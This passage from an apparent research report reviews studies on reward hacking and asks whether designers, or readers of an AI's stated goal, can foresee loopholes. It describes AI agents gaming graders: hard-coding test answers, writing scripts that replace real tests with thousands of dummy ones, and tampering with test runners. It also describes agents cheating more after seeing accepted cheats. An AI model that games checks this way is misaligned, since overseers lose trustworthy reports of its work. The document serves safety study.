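Even testing an objective may not show what it rewards if the system used in the test is too weak. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one, mostly varying the size of the agents' neural networks. More capable agents tended to score higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, with the true reward falling in five of the nine cases.

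| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Sudden change of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at a bottleneck | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Traffic at a merge | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes |
| Traffic at a merge | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes |
| Diabetes | Medical risk in place of total cost | No |

In the second case, a few computer-controlled cars had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Stopping can score better when the objective is average speed. If 19 cars on the highway slow down to let one car in, and all 20 then travel at 25 metres per second, their average speed is 25. If the last car stops for good and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5. The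 stopped car only adds a zero to the average speed, but its passengers never arrive, so it can raise the average commute time without limit.

A designer who tried this reward on a small network would have watched cars merge and concluded that speed was a fair substitute for commuting time. Checking whether the flawed and true rewards were correlated would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because they were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred, though not in this merging task. The shift to hacking often came at a threshold, so extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

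Some of the five failures are debatable. The diabetes agent lowered the patient's medical risk, and its treatment counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues took lowering the patient's costs as the true aim. The proportion of five in nine is also weak evidence about ordinary designers, since the researchers put the flaws in on purpose. But they did not plan all of the loopholes. In Riverraid they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

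Pan and colleagues' 2022 agents were small networks that combined the ability to find an exploit with the tendency to use it. Later evidence from language models separates the two. The ability has clearly grown, judging by how many more loopholes the newer Claude model found in Rajan's audit. Rogero's review found mixed evidence on the tendency, perhaps because developers also train newer models against reward hacking. The growth in ability is enough to make a designer's old tests unreliable.

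### Missing branches

Psychologists have studied two habits of mind that may make this harder. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. It had branches for reasons a car might not start, such as the battery, fuel system, ignition and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated how many failures in a hundred belonged to each branch.

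In a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people looked at a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with several branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but people put it at about 14%. Experienced mechanics also raised it far too little, even though they dealt with the missing causes at work.

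An objective resembles the shortened fault tree. It lists conditions, and a missing condition leaves no visible gap. The sorting test looked complete without a check on the contents, and Popov and colleagues' reward looked complete without a condition on which way up the brick was. If anything, omissions were easier to notice in the fault tree, because it ended with a branch for everything else that could go wrong, which a fitness function lacks, and that branch reminded people that the list might be incomplete.

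People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices exposed gaps that people had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as recipes.

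A designer can recall the wording of an objective as a simple fact, but what it rewards depends on how the rule, the environment and the search interact. Designers could easily mistake familiarity with the wording for an understanding of that interaction. If they do, they might learn something by writing out, step by step, how a system would earn the highest score, though these experiments did not test this.

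Both comparisons are analogies, since neither study tested people who design objectives for AI systems. An AI system can find loopholes by searching for ways to score well, but a car does not search for faults its mechanic has overlooked. The nearest direct evidence is Booth and colleagues' finding that most participants rated states one at a time. Better habits of thought would help with mistakes like that one, or with a missing line in a sorting test, but would have helped much less in the geology case, where the hard part was the search.

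## What designers and their tools have predicted correctly

Designers seldom report the loopholes they close before a system exploits them, so the correct predictions on record are mostly ones that were published in advance or made with tools built for the purpose. Most concern the kind of failure, how much harm it does or when it starts. The few that name a particular exploit come mainly from people who deliberately attacked a grader.

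### Six sources of reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed six ways reward hacking can arise, often illustrating them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Each of the six now has at least a rough match in a real system.

| Source named in 2016 | Example given then | A later case | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly observed goals | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | The claw between the camera and the object | Close |
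| Complicated systems | Super Mario, in which a player can run arbitrary code | The Q\*bert bug | Close |
| Abstract rewards | Inputs that fool neural networks | A judge that accepts a single brace as an answer | Close |
| Goodhart's law (a measure stops working once it becomes a target) | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain | CoastRunners | Close |
| Feedback loops | Popular adverts get larger type and become more popular | Goblins in ChatGPT | Partial: the loop ran through training examples |
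| Rewards computed inside the environment | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score | SWE-bench Verified's grader, which trusted a workspace the agent could alter | Close, though auditors built the exploit |

Six matches out of six are less impressive than they look, because almost any loophole would fit somewhere in a list this broad. Some entries also generalised from known cases. Besides the adverts and Super Mario, Amodei and colleagues cited an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Generalising from old cases is a good way to foresee a kind of failure, but it gives designers little idea of where to look for loopholes in a particular reward function.

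Few people knew these kinds of failure better than Amodei and Christiano, who both helped write the list, but at least in the CoastRunners boat race, that knowledge did not let Amodei predict the specific failure. The list's entry on Goodhart's law warns about objectives that seem closely correlated with success until something optimises them hard. Amodei trusted such an objective in the race, which OpenAI wrote about in the same year the list came out, though it may have set up the race before the list was written. Amodei and Christiano then worked on the 2017 study in which the robot only appeared to grasp an object.

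Amodei and colleagues also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. The evidence for this is mixed so far, as are the results of the remedies they proposed. One remedy was to use a second agent to search for behaviour that scores well but that a person would rate badly. Zhong and colleagues later had some success with similar attack-and-repair loops. Amodei's group also suggested combining several rewards, because a combination may be harder to hack. OpenAI combined several for GPT-4o, and adding another helped make the model sycophantic.

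### A reward that DeepSeek avoided

Designers who can do without a risky objective may need to predict only the kind of failure it would lead to. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided such an objective when it trained its reasoning model R1 and an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. For mathematics, programming and logic, it used fixed rules instead of a neural reward model. A program compared the model's final answer, which had to appear in a set format such as a box, with the correct one, or ran the model's code on prepared tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for this choice. DeepSeek expected reward hacking, partly because it had seen that neural reward models are prone to it in large training runs, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

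No fixed rule can decide whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek used a neural reward model for general requests. When preparing its training data, DeepSeek tried to prevent biases based on an answer's position and length. An earlier model compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length overall. The reward model was still hackable. In one run, its scores rose while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming problems. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, which limits the harm even if nobody knows what the model is exploiting.

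DeepSeek's prediction about rule-based checks has proved less accurate. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but audits have since found many test suites that accept wrong code. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman gave R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 identical tasks with tools. R1-Zero, which had learned from rule-based rewards alone, hacked substantially more often.

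This does not show that R1-Zero gamed its rules during training. The comparison is also imperfect, because V3 had been through some reinforcement learning too, and R1-Zero had skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. Still, avoiding neural judges evidently did not stop the model from gaming other graders.

### How much quality is lost

A developer who cannot avoid using a reward model may want to know how far to optimise against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

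They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy rates highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

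$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta) = 2.5$, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the gain is zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the original model's average. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

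Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results when they later tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, even though that is the score a developer can see during training.

Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. It fitted well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as

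$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more improvement and risks making things worse. Data raises this ceiling slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 35%. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, in which a large model again stood in for people.

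A developer can't tell from any of these curves what the model will do to earn its undeserved score. The curve could look the same whether the gold score falls because answers get longer, more flattering or full of goblins. The method also assumes that the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the gap between what raters choose and what those raters want, and they cite the robot that only seemed to grasp as an example. The judges in the robot study preferred the misleading clips, so a curve based on their choices would have shown steady improvement.

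Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. In their reasoning, later models have written about exploiting graders, so the warning now matters much more.

### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the timing of reward hacking before a training run begins. If $H_t$ is the share of attempts at step $t$ that hack, they define the *onset* as

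$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

the first step at which at least half of the attempts hack. They planted two loopholes in a set of programming problems. In one, the prompt announces that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution but does not show it, and a model can write its own version that passes anything. In the other, the grader gives full reward for passing the few examples printed in the prompt, so a model can simply hard-code their answers.

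Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the neural network. For every problem it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it uses these probabilities to generate simulated attempts at the problems scheduled for that step. It then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem and updates the probabilities, both by strengthening or weakening tendencies that training has already produced and by adding new ones. Success on one problem can also change the probabilities for others, by amounts estimated from real training runs. Simulating the whole training run many times gives a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

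Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, of which 2 are hacks and the other 14 fail. The hacks score far above the average, so hacking becomes more likely. If the other 14 are correct instead, all 16 get the same reward and hacking becomes no more likely. When Deng and colleagues put easy problems first, hacking took over sooner than under many other schedules. This may be because the hard problems, where few honest attempts succeed, then came together at the end.

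The data came from 325 training runs with 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking, the step at which it takes over, for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much by chance.

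The 11.3% average error is slightly too favorable. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one of the eight recipes, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts and the runs counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe the average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

How often a model hacked before training was a poor guide to when it would reach onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it. In the main test, the initial rate could not have been used to rank the eight recipes, because they all started from the same model. The differences in onset came from the recipes. Deng and colleagues picked four problem orders that SimHack favoured, and in real training, runs with these orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than runs with four ordinary ones.

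All of this depends on somebody already knowing the loophole. Deng and colleagues had planted both loopholes, could detect their use, and needed real runs with the same loophole and problems before they could simulate anything. An exploit that nobody had thought of would have been classified as "correct" or "something else". A designer who knows a loophole this well would normally close it, but Deng and colleagues reply that developers cannot always close every loophole. Anthropic's backlog of flawed environments supports this.

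Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which worthless answer a model would exploit first, also tested their method more strictly by recording predictions for ten extra runs before training. They named the right answer in nine, and in all nine the exploitation began within the range of steps they had predicted. The initial frequency of each answer was useful here because they combined it with the judge's error rate and compared exploits within one run, not whole recipes. They did not predict that the other exploit would later displace the first, which happened in three of the six runs with only two planted exploits.

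Another warning sign appears only during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tasks with three known loopholes and regularly asked them whether sample solutions were right, whether the tests would accept them and how they might get past the tests. The models' answers improved before regular hacking began, and their scores predicted later hacking even while little was visible. In one example, a model submitted an object that evaluates as equal to anything. At step 40 it answered that this solved the problem. By step 140 it answered that it did not, but submitted it anyway. Higher scores were also associated with misbehaviour on unrelated tests. Amodei and colleagues had not anticipated this link in 2016, when they treated reward hacking as a failure at the task in hand.

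### Attacking a grader before release

SWE-Marathon is a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, such as rewriting the large Kubernetes system in another language. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Desai, Hu and colleagues asked the people who proposed tasks to describe how an agent might cheat. They then told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work, found 12 exploits this way, and patched them before release.

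Afterwards they ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. In 179 runs (13.8%) the agent took at least one step towards a hack. In 132 (10.2%) it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass, but none of these submissions earned any reward.

Some of these attempts were elaborate. The Kubernetes task requires at least 3,000 tests to succeed and none to fail. One agent wrote a build script timed to run after the grader had restored the original files. The script emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. Other agents replaced the program that runs the tests, the kind of tampering that Amodei and colleagues had described. Checks on the test files and tools caught these attempts.

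It is unclear how many of these tricks were among the 12, but the designers did not need to foresee each one. Several defences each block a whole kind of exploit, for example by withholding the final tests until scoring or comparing tools with known originals. The most sophisticated attempt came from an agent that was asked to write a program that rejects invalid code. Its program recognised the invalid examples in the visible tests. This failed because the grader rebuilt its tests from the specification when it scored the work.

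Zero successes in 132 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the grader is safe, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that "tripwires are not proofs". A true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in 132 independent attempts, and these attempts weren't fully independent because many were variations on the same few tricks. The researchers also relied on a language model to spot bypasses, so a successful exploit that left no trace would have counted as honest work.

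The rates also complicate the 2016 forecast about complexity. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Such a large difference between two leading models suggests that training matters at least as much as task complexity.

*Fuzzing* is a less demanding form of attack, in which a program generates many odd inputs to find ones that another program mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for mathematics answers, software commands and code. For each type, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one, generated wrong answers and looked for those that only the faulty verifier accepted. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong code, while the strict ones accepted none.

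Those rates are weak evidence about verifiers in general, because Ray chose the bugs, the wrong answers and the repairs. The speed at which a simple search found exploits is weak evidence for the same reason. The search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, as one would expect if about three quarters of the available answers were exploits.

One mathematics verifier accepted the first number anywhere in a response. Requiring a marked final answer, as DeepSeek did, cut its false acceptances from 100 of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28.

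Ray also tried three existing open-source tools. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number without clearly giving it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a bug depends on how strict one wants to be. A second mathematics checker accepted none of the 60 but could read fewer answer formats. The third tool, for commands, rejected everything because it couldn't read any of the inputs, so its perfect record isn't evidence that it can detect wrong answers.

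### Foresight or an earlier trial run

Finding an exploit by attacking the objective counts as foresight in one sense, since the designer can name the exploit before training or testing begins. But Desai and colleagues found their 12 exploits much as Sims found his, by running a search on the objective and seeing what it did. The difference is that they ran a separate search beforehand. This is excellent engineering but weak evidence that anyone can tell what an objective rewards by reading it.

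Fuzzing relies more on human foresight than an attacking agent does. Ray had to think of tricks like contradictory answers and code that merely prints the expected output before the program could generate them and test which ones worked. An attacking agent doesn't need a list of tricks, but in Rajan's audit, what it found depended heavily on the model.

The numerical forecasts also depended on trial runs. SimHack needed ten real training runs, and Gao and colleagues had to measure part of each curve before extending it. Reading alone produced the 2016 list, which correctly identified kinds of loopholes but was too broad to name specific cases. It also produced Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on which rewards can be added safely, which is exact but covers only the added rewards.

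Trial runs are often the better tool. Attacking a grader for an afternoon will probably reveal more than rereading its code for the same time. But the designer needs an objective that takes few resources to run, an attacker about as capable as the system that will later face the objective, and a place to run the attack where a successful exploit does no harm.

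## Whether the record applies to goals an AI states

Someone who attacks a grader before release has something to run. Someone who reads an AI system's truthful account of its own goal has, at least at first, only a sentence. The record of designers and their objectives suggests that such a reader should not put much trust in their own approval. The argument has four premises:

1. Designers knew their objectives exactly.
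2. They had reason to look for loopholes.
3. They often missed them anyway.
4. Judging a goal that an AI truthfully states is no easier.

It concludes that human approval of a stated goal is weak evidence that the goal is safe, because even if the AI states its goal truthfully, a person probably cannot tell where that goal would lead.

How weak the evidence is depends on how much more often people approve safe goals than unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule,

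$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose that half of all stated goals are safe and that a reader approves 95% of the safe ones. If the reader also approves 60% of the unsafe ones, approval raises the probability that a goal is safe from 50% to only 61%. If the reader approves 20% of the unsafe ones, the probability rises to 83%. Neither rate seems to have been measured for stated goals. Designers stand in for readers in this argument, because a designer who runs a flawed objective has in effect approved it.

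### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described *perverse instantiation*, in which a very capable AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom's goals are plain sentences, so they resemble stated goals more than a fitness function does. But they are thought experiments, and count slightly against the argument because Bostrom found these failures just by thinking about the goals.

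Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls a related problem an *unforeseen maximum*. Someone writing a goal thinks of a good way to satisfy it and stops there, while the AI looks for whatever satisfies it most. By Yudkowsky's account, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a 2009 talk that an AI should aim to keep getting better at compressing its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art, because understanding something allows a shorter description of it. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. A million encrypted bits look random and take about a million bits to store. With the key, a few hundred bits are enough to reproduce them, so the AI would save nearly a million bits with each new key without learning anything about the world.

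Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot treats the reward that its designer wrote as mere evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that a designer whose true reward is $w^*$ writes down the reward $\tilde{w}$ with probability

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, V(\tilde{w};\, w^*, \tilde{M})\right)$$

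Here $\tilde{M}$ is the environment the designer had in mind, $V$ is the true reward that a robot would earn there by optimising $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer chooses well. In one example, the designer pictures a landscape of grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The designer is equally likely to write the same reward whether lava is harmless or disastrous, because lava makes no difference to behaviour in a landscape without any. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava, so a cautious robot avoids the lava.

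Approval of a stated goal probably works in much the same way. It can be good evidence about the situations the reader pictured, but almost none about the others. Approval can therefore still be useful, and it is more useful when the reader pictures more situations.

All three works are about goals that people give to machines. This report builds on their ideas to reconstruct an argument about goals that a machine truthfully reports, using designers' record of foreseeing loopholes as evidence. The weaknesses of that extension should not be attributed to the three works.

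### What designers knew and how hard they looked

Designers did not always know their objectives exactly. Feldt knew the rule for scoring an aircraft brake but not that the recorded force could roll over to zero, and OpenAI could not infer its judges' preferences from the instructions it had written. But other cases did not depend on a hidden bug or an unpredictable judge, including the sorting test, the bicycle bonus and the four-number reward functions in Booth and colleagues' feeding experiment.

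The argument also holds with a weaker premise, that designers knew the wording of their objectives at least as well as a reader would know the wording of a stated goal. This is hard to deny, since most designers had written their objectives themselves. They did not know every detail of the surroundings, but neither does a reader of a stated goal, so the reader has no advantage there.

The claim that designers had reason to look for loopholes is more doubtful. When a run failed, Sims lost only some computing time. If an hour of thought has an even chance of exposing a flaw and a ten-minute run will certainly expose it, a sensible designer starts with the run. The designer's surprise at the result then shows little about what they could have foreseen if they had needed to. Someone asked to approve a powerful AI's goal would presumably think much harder.

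This objection applies well to the early experiments with artificial evolution but less well to recent training. Hamin and Edelman write that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, so developers now know they have a reason to look for flaws. Failures also have more serious consequences now. Anthropic lost three days of training to one, and another made OpenAI withdraw a model that its customers were already using. Even so, these developers expected to see how the system behaved before anything irreversible happened. Nobody in the record had to find every flaw by reading alone, so the record may underestimate how well people can find flaws that way when they have to.

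Designers often missed loopholes, but we cannot estimate how often from anecdotes selected for being surprising. About half of the reward functions in the feeding experiment failed in the harder layout, and attackers found loopholes in 16% to 22% of the tasks in the largest audit. If goals stated by an AI failed at the lower of these rates, a reader who approved one would usually be right. That rate would be fair for sorting programs but alarming for goals that a powerful system will pursue for years.

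### Readers, authors and measures

Someone judging an AI's stated goal could find loopholes more easily because they did not write it. An author has the intended behaviour in mind and may check only that the objective rewards it, whereas a reader can start by looking for loopholes. Yudkowsky saw a flaw in Schmidhuber's proposal during the same talk. Wang and colleagues broke ten benchmarks that other people had written.

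However, their tool could read the code and try out its exploits. Readers without such help have done worse. OpenAI did not write the boat-race score but still trusted it, and the geologists who trusted Semblance do not seem to have been suspicious either. A reader who hopes the AI will be useful shares some of the author's reasons for judging the goal favorably, so readers whose task is to find fault probably have the advantage.

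Stated goals might also be easier to judge because they need not be measurable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Popov and colleagues wanted stacked bricks but also rewarded a raised one. An AI that truthfully said it wanted only stacked bricks would have no reason to flip one over. Much of the record involves such stand-ins, including the average speed of cars and the targets in the boat race. A final goal would not have these flaws.

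A final goal that an AI states could still have loopholes. The goal is itself the aim, rather than a stand-in for it, but it can leave out other things people value. The lens designers, for example, wanted a small blur spot and measured exactly that. The winning lens was 23 metres long because the goal did not mention size, which people also care about.

### An experiment with goals and rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared how well people can use the two. In the main study, they gave three simple tasks to 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. In one task a robot moved a suitcase, in another a robot stacked blocks, and in the third a self-driving car collected a passenger and charged its battery. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as whether the robot was holding the suitcase. A goal was a list of facts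 that had to be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true.

Half of the participants watched a video of a behaviour and wrote a goal and a reward that would produce it. The other half read a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. Two smaller follow-ups repeated the writing task with changes.

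| Task | Answers of each type | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that showed when a fact became false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with points for facts alone and not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 45 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals. The most common mistake was to include an intermediate step in the goal. For example, a robot cannot end up both holding the suitcase and having put it down, so a goal that requires both is impossible to achieve. People described a procedure when the form asked only for a result, much the same confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. In a follow-up with only five people, clearer videos removed most of these mistakes. The low figure of 18% is therefore due more to the original videos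 and forms than to goals in general.

Predicting behaviour is closer to what a reader of a stated goal has to do, and here people were right 42 times out of 45, compared with an average of 15 for guessing. But the study supplied the possible behaviours, while in most of the cases from evolution and reinforcement learning the hard part was thinking of the behaviour. Sims could surely have picked the falling tower as the fastest creature if he had been shown videos of three candidates. The participants also saw only goals and rewards that were correct for the intended behaviour, so the result does not show how often they would have approved a bad one. The tasks were small, with no randomness and no way for an agent to get stuck in a loop, which excludes anything like the circling bicycle.

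The participants' opinions may matter more here than their accuracy. Of those who predicted behaviour, 87% found goals easier than rewards, although they made only one more correct prediction with goals. A goal stated in familiar terms feels easier to understand, and a reader could mistake that feeling for knowing what the goal leads to.

### The reward and the goal a system ends up with

The record is about objectives used for training or search, which need not be goals that any system has. The program that returned an empty list, for example, had no goals. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that this does not by itself make the network seek reward. A system that seeks reward, in Turner's sense, would reliably choose reward over pizza if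 it could have only one. Turner expected that training would not usually produce such systems.

Turner later limited the essay to one family of training methods, in which the system learns from rewards without building a model of its environment. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that many kinds of reinforcement learning do aim at reward. This dispute matters less for stated goals than it may seem. If Turner is right, designers were trying to predict both what a reward would teach a system and what the system would then do, and they could learn the first from a truthful statement of the system's goals.

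A truthful statement of an AI's goal can help designers a great deal. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, and in each one the model had to ask for two unknown values. When they asked it for $6 + 2$, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Anyone who had read a truthful statement of that goal would have seen the problem, even though there was no sign of it in the instructions.

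Another of their examples shows that the second question remains. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more was always better. As it became skilled, it cleared almost the whole area and then earned almost nothing for a long time. If the clumsy agent had truthfully said it wanted to chop trees as fast as possible, an observer who saw nearly all the trees still standing might well have approved. To foresee the result, the observer would have had to combine the goal with the regrowth rule and with skills the agent did not yet have.

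### Systems that understand what people mean

Bostrom's examples depend partly on the AI taking its goal literally, and current language models understand ordinary speech very well. Bostrom anticipated this objection, arguing that an AI could understand that the programmers did not mean for it to implant electrodes in people's brains and still do so, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

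That answer is less convincing when the AI itself reports its goal in ordinary English. If the AI uses words as people do and reports truthfully, it cannot say only that it wants to make people happy when it wants to fit them with electrodes, because it would have to mention the electrodes. In this respect, a stated goal is safer than the same words in a program.

The ordinary meaning of words does not settle every case, however. Anthropic's own documents reached different judgments about the same way around an airline's rule on flight changes. Words like "happy" or "fair" leave far more open, especially in situations that nobody has yet faced. A model can ask what a user meant by an unclear instruction, but there may be no further intention to consult behind a system's own final goal, unless that goal is to do what people want.

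The newest models seem to respect people's intentions more often, even when a loophole is available. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

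Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but it is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in July all five leading models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. This contrasts only weakly with the low rates above, because a model that cheats in 1% of runs also counts as having cheated.

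### Why less cheating is not better foresight

The rate at which a system exploits loopholes is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{loophole}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{loophole}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{found})$$

A designer who foresees loopholes better lowers the first factor. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, which held that factor constant, so the range from 0.8% to 62.8% reflects differences between models. On the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the rate also ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models.

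Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, with the same loopholes each time. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's own infrastructure.

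Designers might deserve some indirect credit, because a model has fewer chances to learn to cheat if its training contains fewer loopholes. But Anthropic, for one, relied on automated reviews and on watching its models to find those loopholes. This is progress in auditing, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can judge an objective by reading it.

Low rates of cheating can also depend on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

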